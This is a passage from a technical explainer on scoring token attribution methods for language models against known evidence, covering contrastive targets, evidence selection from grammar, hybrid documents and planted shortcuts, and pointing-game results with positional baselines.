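# Scoring token attributions against known evidence: pointing game, mean reciprocal rank and relevance mass

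## What is being scored: attributions and known evidence

Feature attribution techniques explain single outputs of a machine-learning model. For a language model, an attribution method takes an input text and an output, and gives each piece of the text a number for how much it contributed to that output. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often give different numbers for the same model and text. One way to choose between them is to run them on texts where we already know which words should decide the output, and measure how much of the attribution falls on those words. The idea came from computer vision, where the test is whether the highlighted part of a picture is on the right object. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) applied it to text.

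### Tokens, logits and attribution scores

A language model processes text as tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer words are split into several. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and Llama 3's has 128,256, so the two models can split the same sentence differently. The example from here on is the unfinished sentence "The keys to the old cabinet", treated as six tokens, one per word.

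The model turns each token into a list of numbers (its embedding), passes these through a stack of layers, and ends with a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to give the probabilities for the next token. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little by itself. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If the logit for "are" exceeds the logit for "is" by 2, the model gives "are" e², or about 7.4, times the probability of "is".

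The example sets out to explain that difference, that is, why the model predicts "are" rather than "is". English requires "are" because the subject, "keys", is plural. A model that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", would wrongly choose "is". Linguists and model-builders call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor. Because the question compares two words, the target is the logit of the predicted word minus the logit of a named alternative. This report calls it the contrastive target. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced this kind of target for language models.

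An attribution score, or relevance, is the number a method gives to one input token for one such output. It is also called saliency, contribution or importance. If a method can return negative scores, a positive score on "keys" means "keys" pushed the model towards "are", and a negative score on "cabinet" means "cabinet" pushed it towards "is".

### Six attribution methods

Six methods recur in the comparisons below. Several use the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each number in a token's embedding.

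| Method | A token's score | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | The overall size of the gradient at that token | Never negative |
| Gradient×input | The gradient multiplied by the embedding, entry by entry, and summed | Either |
| Erasure (leave-one-out) | The output with the token minus the output without it | Either |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | The amount of the output that arrives at the token when one hands the output back through the layers | Either |
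| AttnLRP | The same, with extra rules for the attention mechanism | Either |
| ALTI-Logit | What the attention blocks add to the logit on the token's account, summed over layers | Either |

Erasure scores a token by how much the model's output changes when that token is removed. Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" is 2.0 on the full sentence and −0.5 without "keys". Then "keys" scores 2.5. If removing "cabinet" raises the difference to 2.6, "cabinet" scores −0.6. Erasure requires one extra run of the model per token.

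LRP needs only one backward pass, from the output to the input. At each step, a neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed in the forward pass. If a neuron has a value and relevance of 10, built from contributions of 6, 5 and −1, it passes back 6, 5 and −1, which is how negative scores arise. Attention, which moves information between token positions in a transformer (the architecture of GPT-2, Llama 3 and most other large language models), complicates this because it multiplies attention weights by the content they carry, and both depend on the input. Plain LRP treats the weights as constants, so all the relevance follows the content. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead splits the relevance equally between the two factors and adds a rule for passing the weights' half back through the softmax inside attention.

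Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) introduced ALTI-Logit in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. In their example, two positions inside the model add 10 and 4 to the logit of the word "time". By that depth, each position holds a blend of several input tokens. The token "upon" makes up half of the first blend and a quarter of the second, so ALTI-Logit assigns "upon" a score of 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

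Only some of these methods divide up a fixed quantity. With LRP, the token scores add up to the logit, apart from what the model's constant terms (biases) absorb. AttnLRP follows the same principle, but its softmax rule also absorbs some relevance. ALTI-Logit does not trace the contributions of the feed-forward blocks (the layers between the attention blocks) back to individual tokens, so these contributions must be added to its token scores to reach the logit. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, group these three as decomposition methods for that reason. For a transformer, gradient norm, gradient×input and erasure scores are not guaranteed to add up to a fixed quantity.

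The sign column matters because gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to a token but discards the direction, so it cannot separate a word that supports "are" from a word that supports "is". Yin and Neubig used, among other measures, the plain sum of the scores on the evidence. Ferrando and colleagues dropped that measure because it favours a method whose scores are all positive, as gradient norm's are.

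### Why a comparison needs an outside standard

Attribution methods often disagree, so the choice between them matters. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the participating data scientists reported meeting conflicting explanations in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite the same research as finding that, across six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the features. Ferrando and colleagues give an example close to the running one, in which GPT-2 has to choose between "has" and "have" and the subject is "report". Gradient norm, gradient×input and erasure all fail to single out "report", and they also disagree with one another.

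Part of the trouble is that the methods compute different things. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a function that multiplies three inputs. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. Under AttnLRP's rule of equal splitting, a network that computes (2 × 3) × 4 gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12, while one that computes 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. Erasure gives each input 24 in both networks, because setting any one of them to zero makes the product zero. You et al. reasonably count the dependence on bracketing as a defect. But the methods would still differ without it, because AttnLRP divides the 24 among the inputs, while erasure measures how much the output changes when one input is removed.

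Some disagreement between attribution methods comes from biases in the methods themselves. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on random strings of twenty full stops and commas with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and no position or symbol deserved more credit than another. On one of these classifiers, a simple gradient method still gave the first token the highest score far too often. Integrated gradients, a refinement that averages gradients along a path from a blank input, spread its highest scores more evenly across positions but favoured full stops over commas. Anyone looking only at the highlighted text could easily mistake these biases for facts about the model.

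Agreement among attribution methods is some evidence that they are right, but it counts for little when the methods are not independent. In experiments by Kamp and colleagues, the method that differed most from the rest was also the most biased. But Sarpong and Commey note that in simple networks with rectified linear units and no bias terms, a standard form of LRP gives exactly the same scores as gradient×input, so the agreement between these two methods there follows from algebra.

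Another option is to treat one attribution method as the standard and score the others against it. You et al. use erasure this way because it depends only on the model's outputs, not on how the network arranges its computation. In their tests on sentiment classification, plain LRP (which they call CP-LRP) agreed with erasure more closely than AttnLRP did. However, AttnLRP does better on tests that add or delete many tokens in order of their scores. The ranking of the two therefore depends on the standard chosen, and using erasure as the standard makes it impossible to evaluate erasure itself.

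Sarpong and Commey point out that no ground-truth attribution exists to measure against. We can't know the correct score for each token, but we sometimes know which tokens the output should depend on. These are the evidence tokens, and the running example has one, "keys".

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Knowing which tokens should matter does not tell us which tokens did matter to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard terms for this distinction. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output and plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and it can be either one without the other.

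Poerner and colleagues give an example from a well-known collection of newsgroup posts, in which the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A topic classifier trained on the collection has probably learned to treat the name as a sign of electronics. LRP marked the name as relevant in one such post, but the human annotator did not, knowing that a surname has nothing to do with electronics. Scoring LRP against the human's labels therefore penalizes it for an attribution that very likely described the classifier correctly.

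Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels at all. Read strictly, that rules out much of what the following sections describe. The best reply is that in some tasks grammar leaves the model very little choice about which words to rely on. In "The keys to the old cabinet", only "keys" is plural. "The", "to" and "old" are the same with a singular or plural subject, and "cabinet" suggests a singular verb, which would be wrong. A model that gets the verb right over thousands of such sentences, with both singular and plural subjects, must be taking the number from the subject somehow.

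This is a good reply, but it holds better across many sentences than for any single one. A model that generally favours plural verbs would produce "are" here without using "keys" at all. The argument also fails when the model gets the verb wrong. *diagNNose* (2020), a paper on a software library for analysing language models, includes a sentence on which the model DistilRoBERTa gives the singular "approves" a higher logit than the correct "approve". A faithful attribution for that output may well point to the attractor, and a metric that counts only the subject as evidence would give it a low score. Arras and colleagues therefore score only the sentences that the model completes correctly.

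Outside grammar, the evidence is less certain. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (April 2026) compares methods on question answering, using as evidence the tokens that two other models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, marked as necessary for the answer. It is not known whether the model under study used the same tokens, so a high score on this test is closer to a measure of plausibility than a high score on verb agreement is.

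We cannot directly observe a model's decision process, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses. The metrics treated here all assume that the model relied on the evidence tokens. The stronger the case for that assumption, the more we can infer about faithfulness from a score.

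### The running example

Suppose that three methods explain "are" rather than "is" and return the scores below. They are invented, and small enough to check by hand.

| Method | The | keys | to | the | old | cabinet | Is the top token evidence? | Share of positive attribution on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | **0.40** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Yes | 40% |
| B | 0.05 | **0.45** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | No | 45% |
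| C | 0 | **0.30** | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | Yes | 100% |

Method A ranks "keys" highest and B ranks the attractor highest, so A does better on the first question. B does better on the second, 45% to 40%, because A scatters 0.30 over "The", "to", "the" and "old", where B puts almost nothing. Reporting only one of the two columns could make either method look better, depending on which column was chosen.

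The table includes C because of its negative scores. Its only positive score is on "keys", so its share is perfect. The −0.40 on "cabinet" is sensible, since a singular noun should count against "are". The −0.20 on "to" is harder to defend, but it is not counted in the share. C's scores add up to −0.30 even though the model gave "are" the higher logit, so they cannot account for the whole logit difference. Some of it must lie outside the token scores, as it does in ALTI-Logit, where part of the difference comes from the feed-forward blocks.

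The metrics fall into three families. The pointing game tests only whether the top-ranked token is evidence. Rank measures, usually mean reciprocal rank, depend on how far down the list the first evidence token appears, so B gets some credit for having "keys" in second place. Mass measures give the share of the attribution that falls on the evidence.

The procedure is the same for every metric. The evaluator chooses the evidence tokens and the output to explain before looking at any attributions, then computes the scores and the metrics. The next step is to correct for factors unrelated to the method's quality, such as how the tokeniser splits words and how long the text is. Random scores would rank "keys" first one time in six here, and far less often in a long paragraph. Finally, the evaluator compares the methods, noting where the metrics rank them differently, and reports the choices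 made along with the numbers.

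## Choosing evidence tokens and the output to explain

Before scoring attributions, an evaluator has to choose which output to explain and which input tokens count as evidence for it. The second choice depends on the first. In "The keys to the old cabinet", "keys" is the evidence when explaining why the model predicts "are" rather than "is", but not when explaining why it predicts "are" rather than "were", because a verb's tense doesn't depend on its subject.

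### Why "barking" instead of "crying"

Yin and Neubig use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An attribution for the logit of "barking" alone usually gives its highest score to "from", the word just before the gap. This is correct but uninformative, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", which rules out most of the vocabulary but supports "crying" and "walking" about as much as "barking". Subtracting the logit of "crying" removes what the two words have in common, and "dog" stands out. Subtracting the logit of "walking" makes "stop" stand out instead, since barking is something people want to stop.

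The arithmetic is easiest to see with erasure. In this invented example, the first three columns of numbers show how far each logit falls when the evaluator removes one word from the prompt. A negative number means the logit rises.

| Word removed | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
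| dog | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 | **2.0** | 0.3 |
| stop | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.2 | **1.4** |

For five of the six methods described earlier, the contrastive score is this subtraction. For gradient norm, the evaluator instead subtracts one gradient from the other and takes the norm of the result, which generally does not equal the difference between the two norms. Logits and log-probabilities give the same result as targets, because the softmax divides by the same sum for both words and the sum cancels.

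Yin and Neubig tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found that contrastive attributions generally matched the known evidence better than ordinary attributions, some of which did no better than random scores. The improvement tended to be larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word, as one would expect if the main benefit comes from cancelling the influence of the word next to the gap.

The alternative word should differ from the predicted one only in the property that the evidence controls. Arras and colleagues use the same verb in the opposite number. If the words also differed in meaning, as "are" and "seems" do, the attribution would mix evidence about number with evidence about meaning, and "keys" would no longer be the only relevant evidence.

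Longer outputs need more care because each word a model generates becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until the evaluator specifies five things: the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output, the process that generates it, and the tokens that may receive attribution. For example, when a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the French words already written are good predictors of "noir", so a method that gives them high scores may be describing the prediction correctly. An evaluator who had marked "black" as the evidence would still count those scores as a failure.

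Attribution to tokens the model has already generated can affect scores a great deal. On 120 factual questions, Nguyen found that the generated answer tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%. If all the evidence tokens had been in the question, they could have received at most about a quarter of the attribution, however well the method ranked the question's words. The remedy is to let only the prompt receive attribution. The generated tokens stay in the model's input, but the method does not vary or score them. The agreement sentences don't have this problem, because the model generates nothing before the single word it predicts.

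### Evidence from grammar

Grammar is a useful source of evidence because a program can find the relevant words without human annotators. Arras and colleagues started from 29,985 Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected in 2016 and Goldberg re-released in 2019. Each sentence has a present-tense verb with one to four attractors between it and its subject.

They removed 46 sentences whose verb has the same form in the singular and the plural. They then used a dependency parser, a program that identifies grammatical relations between words, to find the subject of each verb. They dropped 1,005 sentences in which the parser did not label that relation as an ordinary subject, and 148 in which it did not label the verb as present tense. That left 28,786 sentences, about two thirds of them with a plural verb.

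The remaining filters depend on the model. The target compares the logits of two tokens, so each verb form must be a single token in the model's vocabulary. The subject must not make up the whole input, because then every method would get a perfect score. GPT-2 and Llama 3 are given only the words before the verb, so their examples must have the subject before it. BERT fills in a blank using the text on both sides, so it is also given the words after the verb. The final sets contain 28,472 examples for BERT, 28,602 for GPT-2 and 28,629 for Llama 3.

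Unless the parser makes an error, this procedure selects as evidence the word that the verb has to agree with. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the parser makes mistakes and that Wikipedia contains typing errors and ungrammatical sentences. They believe this noise does not noticeably affect comparisons between methods, which is plausible, but they do not report checking the labels by hand.

Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is acceptable English, so each pair supplies both the predicted word and its alternative. Yin and Neubig wrote a rule for finding the evidence in each of five grammatical phenomena.

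| Phenomenon | Acceptable / unacceptable word | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement | Katherine can't help **herself / himself** | Katherine |
| Verb and its arguments | Amanda was respected by some **waitresses / picture** | respected |
| Determiner and noun | Phillip was lifting this **mouse / mice** | this |
| Negative polarity | Even these trucks have **often / ever** slowed | Even |
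| Subject and verb | A sketch of lights **doesn't / don't** appear | sketch |

The rules are reliable on BLiMP because its sentences are short and regular, but Yin and Neubig warn that the rules may not work on other text. The fourth rule is doubtful even on BLiMP. "Ever" is wrong in that sentence because nothing negative comes before it, and removing "Even" would not fix the error. The error comes from a missing word, which no input token can represent. A low score on this set may therefore be due to the evidence rather than the attribution method.

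### What a labelling error costs

Ferrando and colleagues had earlier built a benchmark from the same Wikipedia sentences. According to Arras and colleagues, that benchmark uses the first subject in each sentence as the evidence, which is wrong whenever the verb belongs to a later clause. In "The guard says the keys to the old cabinet", the first subject is "guard", but the next word, "are", has to agree with "keys". If "guard" is used as the evidence, a method that correctly ranks "keys" first and "guard" fifth gets a reciprocal rank of 1/5 instead of 1.

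For ALTI-Logit on the smallest GPT-2, Ferrando and colleagues reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60, while Arras and colleagues got 0.81 with the correct subjects labelled. The two studies also filtered their sentences differently, so the labelling error may not explain the whole gap. If it does, at least a fifth of the sentences were mislabelled, because the average fell by 0.21 and a wrong label can lower a sentence's reciprocal rank by at most 1. At that rate, someone reading twenty of the labelled sentences would almost certainly have found a mistake.

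Despite the error, the three methods that both studies tested ranked in the same order: ALTI-Logit first, gradient norm second and gradient×input third. But the error shrank the gap between first and last, and an error of this size could easily hide a real difference between methods that score closer together.

### Documents stitched from several classes

Agreement sentences test whether a method can find one decisive word. Topic and sentiment classifiers combine many weaker clues, and marking them by hand is slow. Poerner and colleagues avoided hand-marking by building hybrid documents. They split test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences, and joined them ten at a time. A hybrid might contain two sentences from posts about Middle East politics and eight from posts about other subjects. If the classifier assigns it to Middle East politics, every word in those two sentences counts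 as evidence.

They did this with newsgroup posts from 20 categories and Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses from two categories. They discarded documents for which the classifier chose a class that none of the ten sentences came from, because this left no evidence. That removed 14% to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids and less than 0.1% of the Yelp hybrids.

The construction guarantees little more than where each sentence came from. Poerner and colleagues point out that a sentence from a positive review may be neutral or even negative, so a method can get credit for highlighting a word that should not support the prediction. They assume only that the most relevant words will, on average, be in a sentence of the right class. This assumption suits a metric based on the top-scoring word, but it suits measures of the share of attribution on evidence less well, since most words in the "right"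 sentences are function words that a good method should not highlight.

### Planted shortcuts

Choosing evidence tokens by grammar or with hybrid documents requires an assumption about what the model uses. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) instead inserted tokens that predict the label and checked that the model used them. They added 20% more examples to three labelled datasets, two of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments marked as toxic or not. Each new example was a copy of an existing text with special tokens inserted, and those tokens alone determined its label.

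They tried three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token.** The invented token "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context.** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens appear, and the label depends on which comes first.

For the last two, they also inserted single special tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that the model could not rely on only half of the rule.

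Two tests then establish that the special tokens are the evidence. The first measures accuracy on new texts that all contain a shortcut. The BERT models reached at least 99.7% on every such test set, and the LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time) at least 99.8%. The second test runs the same texts through models trained without the shortcut. Those models scored 50%, the same as guessing, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. Accuracy on the unaltered test texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

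Sarpong and Commey single out this protocol because it shows what the model relied on, which human annotations can't do. They contrast it with ERASER, a benchmark in which people marked the evidence in each text. On ERASER, methods that do well on tests of the model's behaviour often miss the marked tokens.

Near-perfect accuracy shows that the shortcut decides the label, but not that the other words contribute nothing to the logit. In a film review that contains both "#1" and "terrible", the word "terrible" may still lower the logit slightly, even though "#1" decides the label. A faithful method would then give "terrible" a small attribution score. The protocol therefore gives better grounds for expecting the shortcut tokens to rank at the top than for expecting them to receive all the attribution. Bastings and colleagues accordingly used rank-based metrics.

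Planting a shortcut also means training the model, so the results describe an altered copy, not the model someone wants to explain, and may not transfer. Bastings and colleagues tested only English texts with two classes, and found that a method could do very well on BERT but poorly on an LSTM, or reliably find a single token but miss one token of a pair.

### Controlled word changes

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular classic books and rewrote each by hand in a female, a male and a non-binary version. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". They trained models to classify sentences by version, and the altered words are the evidence.

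A harder set changes only the words that refer to the subject, so the male version becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt". "Aunt" is gendered, but it now appears in all three versions, so it doesn't help predict the label and is not evidence.

The dataset's construction guarantees that, across the whole collection, the altered words are associated with the label and the other words are not. A single sentence may still contain more evidence than is needed to predict the label. For example, "She" and "her" both give the answer, and a model could use just one of them. Wilming and colleagues therefore chose a metric that does not penalise a method for ignoring some of the evidence.

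A model could also use words that carry no information in this data. BERT was pretrained on other text and may associate "kitchen" with women. If that association affects its output, a faithful method should show it, and the method will score lower on the benchmark as a result. Wilming and colleagues treat this as part of what they want to measure. They retrained different parts of BERT and found that attribution scores changed even among versions with nearly equal accuracy, which they explain partly by leftover gender bias in the model. That is a reasonable use of the dataset, but a low score may then reflect a fault in the model, the method or both.

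### Why wrong predictions usually drop out

Most evaluators score only correct predictions, because a faithful attribution for a wrong verb may well point to the attractor. This excludes little data, since the models that Arras and colleagues tested were right on 92% to 97% of the sentences.

Ferrando and colleagues offer some direct support for the practice. They found that the evidence tokens tended to add less to the logit difference when the largest GPT-2 model chose incorrectly than when it chose correctly. They measured this with ALTI-Logit, one of the methods under evaluation, so the result is not independent evidence, but it agrees with what one would expect.

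Alongside the usual test, Poerner and colleagues ran a looser one that let them score roughly 20,000 sentences the models got wrong. In the looser test, the top-scoring word has to be a noun that matches the number (singular or plural) the model predicted, whether or not that prediction is correct. If the model predicts "is", then "cabinet" is an acceptable answer. This test doesn't show whether a method found the right singular noun when there are several, but it covers the mistakes, which are often the outputs people most want explained.

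A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model used the evidence, because a model that guesses between two options is right half the time. The smallest GPT-2 gets 8% of the sentences wrong. If those were all wrong guesses, it would have guessed right on about another 8%, which is roughly one in eleven of the correct answers being scored.

### When the model uses other tokens

The main objection to the whole approach is that if the evaluator marks "keys" but the model relies on something else, a method that accurately identifies what the model used loses points.

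Words other than the subject can also indicate the verb's number. Poerner and colleagues give the example "few if any events in history", where the next word is "are". The subject is "events", but "few" signals a plural just as clearly. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two of the BLiMP agreement sets because many of their sentences begin with words like "many" and "most". Arras and colleagues use sentences from ordinary prose, and their filters don't remove such cases. BERT has additional evidence because it also receives the words after the verb. In "The keys to the old cabinet ___ on their hook", the word "their" indicates that the verb is plural.

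In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tested four openly available models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few "pivotal" words. For example, one prompt presents "Katherine can't help herself" as grammatical and "Katherine can't help himself" as its ungrammatical counterpart, and a second prompt swaps the two. They computed each token's perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability the model gave that token, and measured how much of the difference in perplexity between the two prompts fell on the pivotal words.

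Pivotal words accounted for more of the difference than other words. But according to the paper's summary, they never accounted for all of it, even on tasks where the models were highly accurate. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely on cues other than the linguistically expected ones.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In the detailed results for one of the five tasks, which involves ambiguous sentences, the pivotal words sometimes account for the entire difference. In a control task, one prompt sentence contained only invented words and the other had a single real word among them. Only the real word should matter there, but its score peaked at about 0.6 out of 1. Prins and colleagues suggest that the real word disturbs the model's predictions for the invented words around it. The same could happen in ordinary sentences, and it would not mean that the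 model was relying on the surrounding words.

One of their two measures also has a built-in ceiling. It averages the pivotal words' shares instead of summing them, then subtracts the share of a typical token. If two pivotal words, such as "herself" and "himself", together account for everything, the average is one half, which is roughly the maximum reported for both BLiMP tasks. The other measure uses the sum and has no such ceiling. On that measure too, the models could be accurate while the pivotal words' share was low, so the finding remains, but its size is hard to judge.

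More important here, the study measures the model's surprisal at "herself". In an attribution test, "herself" is the output and "Katherine" is the evidence, but surprisal doesn't measure how much the model relied on "Katherine". The study is a good reason not to infer from high accuracy that a model works as a linguist would expect, but it can't show how often the evidence labels in an agreement benchmark are wrong.

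Poerner and colleagues say that wrong evidence labels make the absolute scores unreliable but leave comparisons between methods valid. This holds only if the wrong labels hurt every method equally, and they may not. Suppose the subject is labelled as the evidence in 100 sentences, but the model relies on it in only 90. A perfectly faithful method would rank the subject first 90 times, while a useless method that always picks the first noun could score 100 if the subject always comes first. Differences between methods shouldn't count for much if they are smaller than the plausible share of wrong labels.

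The usual reply is to test models on sentences with attractors, but these rule out only the shortcuts that lead to the wrong answer. A model that copied the number of the nearest noun would get nearly all of the Wikipedia sentences wrong, and one that always chose the plural would get about a third of them wrong. Models that are right more than nine times in ten must be doing something better, most likely using the subject. They could still be relying on "few", which leads to the right answer. The model also has to work out that the subject is "keys" and not "cabinet", and the preposition "to" is a useful clue. In the running example, Method A gave "to" a score of 0.10, which might be accurate even though "to" is not on the list of evidence.

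Evaluators can check whether the model relies on the subject in each sentence by changing "keys" to "key" and seeing whether it switches to "is". If it does, its choice depends on the subject, though perhaps not on the subject alone. Evaluators can drop the sentences where it doesn't switch, because they are poor tests.

Planted shortcuts are a stronger reply, because the model's reliance on them has been measured. Networks with hand-set weights give the strongest guarantee. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four small LSTMs so that they solved simple symbol-sorting tasks perfectly and by a known procedure. All five attribution methods Hao tested on them produced wrong results, and hidden reliance on other tokens can't explain those errors.

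Such a test can't show how the same methods behave on a large trained transformer, which differs from a hand-built LSTM in almost every respect. Bastings and colleagues raise this objection to fully artificial tests, so they mix their planted examples with real text. Even when every weight is known, someone has to decide what counts as a correct attribution. For example, when an output requires two symbols together, the weights don't determine whether each should get half the credit or all of it.

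## Pointing game: is the top token evidence?

The pointing game is the simplest of the metrics. An example counts as a hit if its highest-scoring token is an evidence token, and pointing game accuracy (PG) is the share of hits among N examples:

PG = (hit₁ + hit₂ + … + hit_N) / N

Here hitᵢ is 1 if the highest-scoring token of example i is in its set of evidence tokens Eᵢ, and 0 otherwise. In the top-k version, hitᵢ is 1 if at least one of the k highest-scoring tokens is in Eᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

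For the three invented methods and "The keys to the old cabinet", the results are:

| Method | Highest token | Hit, k = 1 | Two highest tokens | Hit, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | keys | 1 | keys, cabinet | 1 |
| B | cabinet | 0 | cabinet, keys | 1 |
| C | keys | 1 | keys, and one of three tokens tied at 0 | 1 |

Raising k to 2 gives B a hit even though it ranks the attractor just ahead of the subject, so the sentence no longer distinguishes the methods. It also makes a chance hit more likely, since two tokens picked at random from the six include "keys" one time in three.

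Arras and colleagues use k = 2 on their Wikipedia sentences. On the smallest GPT-2, the subject is among the top two tokens in 86.7% of sentences for ALTI-Logit, 73.8% for LRP, 70.5% for AttnLRP and 59.2% for gradient norm. Gradient×input reaches only 26.2%, slightly below the 27.7% for random scores. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, AttnLRP scores highest, at 88.4%, and gradient norm drops to 28.3%, compared with 24.1% for random scores. They can't yet explain why the order changes so much between model families.

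### The centre of the picture

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game for image classifiers. The evaluator names a kind of object in the picture, the attribution method scores every pixel for it, and the highest-scoring pixel has to fall on an object of that kind. Zhang and colleagues widened the target by 15 pixels because one method produced maps only 7 pixels across at their narrowest and could not place a peak precisely.

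They also ran a baseline that ignores the classifier and always points to the centre of the picture. On one standard test set, the baseline scored 69.5% and LRP, applied to one of their networks, scored 68.1%. LRP's score would have looked decent without the baseline. On a second set with more crowded pictures, the baseline scored only 27.7% and LRP 32.5%.

Photographs tend to have one large object near the middle. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) avoids this by using artificial scenes with three to ten objects in random places and asking the model about particular ones.

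### The last word before the verb

In text, a simple positional rule can often find the evidence. English subjects usually stand close to their verbs, so Poerner and colleagues included a baseline that always picks the word directly before the verb. It found the subject in 66% to 67% of their agreement sentences, compared with 27% for a randomly chosen word. An attribution method's score is impressive only if it beats this positional baseline.

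Poerner and colleagues trained LSTMs and similar networks to predict from the preceding words whether a verb is singular or plural. For the hybrid documents, they trained the same kinds of network plus a convolutional one. The table gives the range of pointing game accuracy across networks for selected methods. LIMSSE, which they introduced, runs the model on short snippets of the text and fits a weight for each word to the model's outputs.

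| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 84–92% | 79–89% | 86–91% |
| LIMSSE (fitted to raw class scores) | 91–94% | 83–89% | 62–67% |
| Erasure (one word blanked out) | 61–84% | 60–82% | 85–91% |
| Gradient norm | 61–70% | 25–79% | 19–63% |
| Word before the verb | – | – | 66–67% |
| Random word | 66–70% | 19–22% | 27% |

LIMSSE is the best of these on hybrid documents, but on agreement it does no better than pointing at the last word. Poerner and colleagues expected this, because LIMSSE uses snippets of at most six words and so can't detect a link between words further apart. In one of their examples, it highlights any singular noun. Gradient norm scores up to 70% on Yelp, but a random word scores the same, because Yelp has only two classes and most of the sentences in a hybrid document come from the predicted one.

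LRP also scored higher on the sentences that the networks got wrong, where any noun with the predicted number counts as a hit. It scored 52% to 63%, compared with 21% to 27% for choosing the word before the verb and 12% or 13% for choosing a random word.

The right positional baseline depends on the test set. Every sentence in the set that Arras and colleagues used has an attractor between the subject and the verb, so neither the last word before the verb nor the nearest noun is ever the subject, and both baselines would score zero. A rule that picks the first noun could still do well, since many sentences open with their subject. The first token is also worth checking, because Kamp and colleagues found a gradient method that favoured it for no good reason. On a BLiMP sentence like "Katherine can't help herself", that bias would produce a hit. It takes almost no effort to run all four rules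 (last word, nearest noun, first noun, first token) and report the best one beside the attribution methods.

### A miss can be the model's doing

Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, took LRP as given and used the pointing game to test whether an LSTM language model relied on the subject. Poerner and colleagues had instead assumed that their networks relied on the subject and tested the attribution methods. Hao's sentences came from templates, so all the sentences in a group had the same structure, and the target was contrastive. A hit required the subject to have the largest absolute score.

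| Structure | Example (verb to predict in bold) | Model correct | Subject on top | Other noun on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The senators **laugh** | 100% | 65% | – |
| Prepositional phrase | The surgeon in front of the ministers **laughs** | 84% | 32% | 28% |
| Object relative clause | The officers that the parents hate **laugh** | 69% | 16% | 22% |
| Two joined verbs | The farmers smile and **swim** | 99% | 25% | – |

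Even the 65% is weaker than it looks, because the simple sentences have only two words before the verb and a random pick would be right half the time. The other word, "The", often gets a score as large as the noun's, although it has the same form in the singular and the plural.

The 16% on object relative clauses probably reflects a weakness in the model more than in LRP. The model picks the right verb form only 69% of the time there, against 50% for guessing, and Hao concludes that it can't handle the construction, so a faithful attribution need not rank the subject first.

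With the joined verbs, by contrast, the model is almost always right, but the subject is the top token in only a quarter of the sentences. "Smile" is already plural and "swim" has to match it, so the model can copy the number from the first verb without using the subject. The first verb is therefore good evidence too, but the label doesn't include it.

Across all the structures, the pointing game score rose with the model's accuracy (correlation 0.65). Anyone comparing attribution methods should therefore break the results down by sentence type and drop the types the model can't do, because otherwise the average partly measures how well the model handles grammar.

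### Signed or absolute scores

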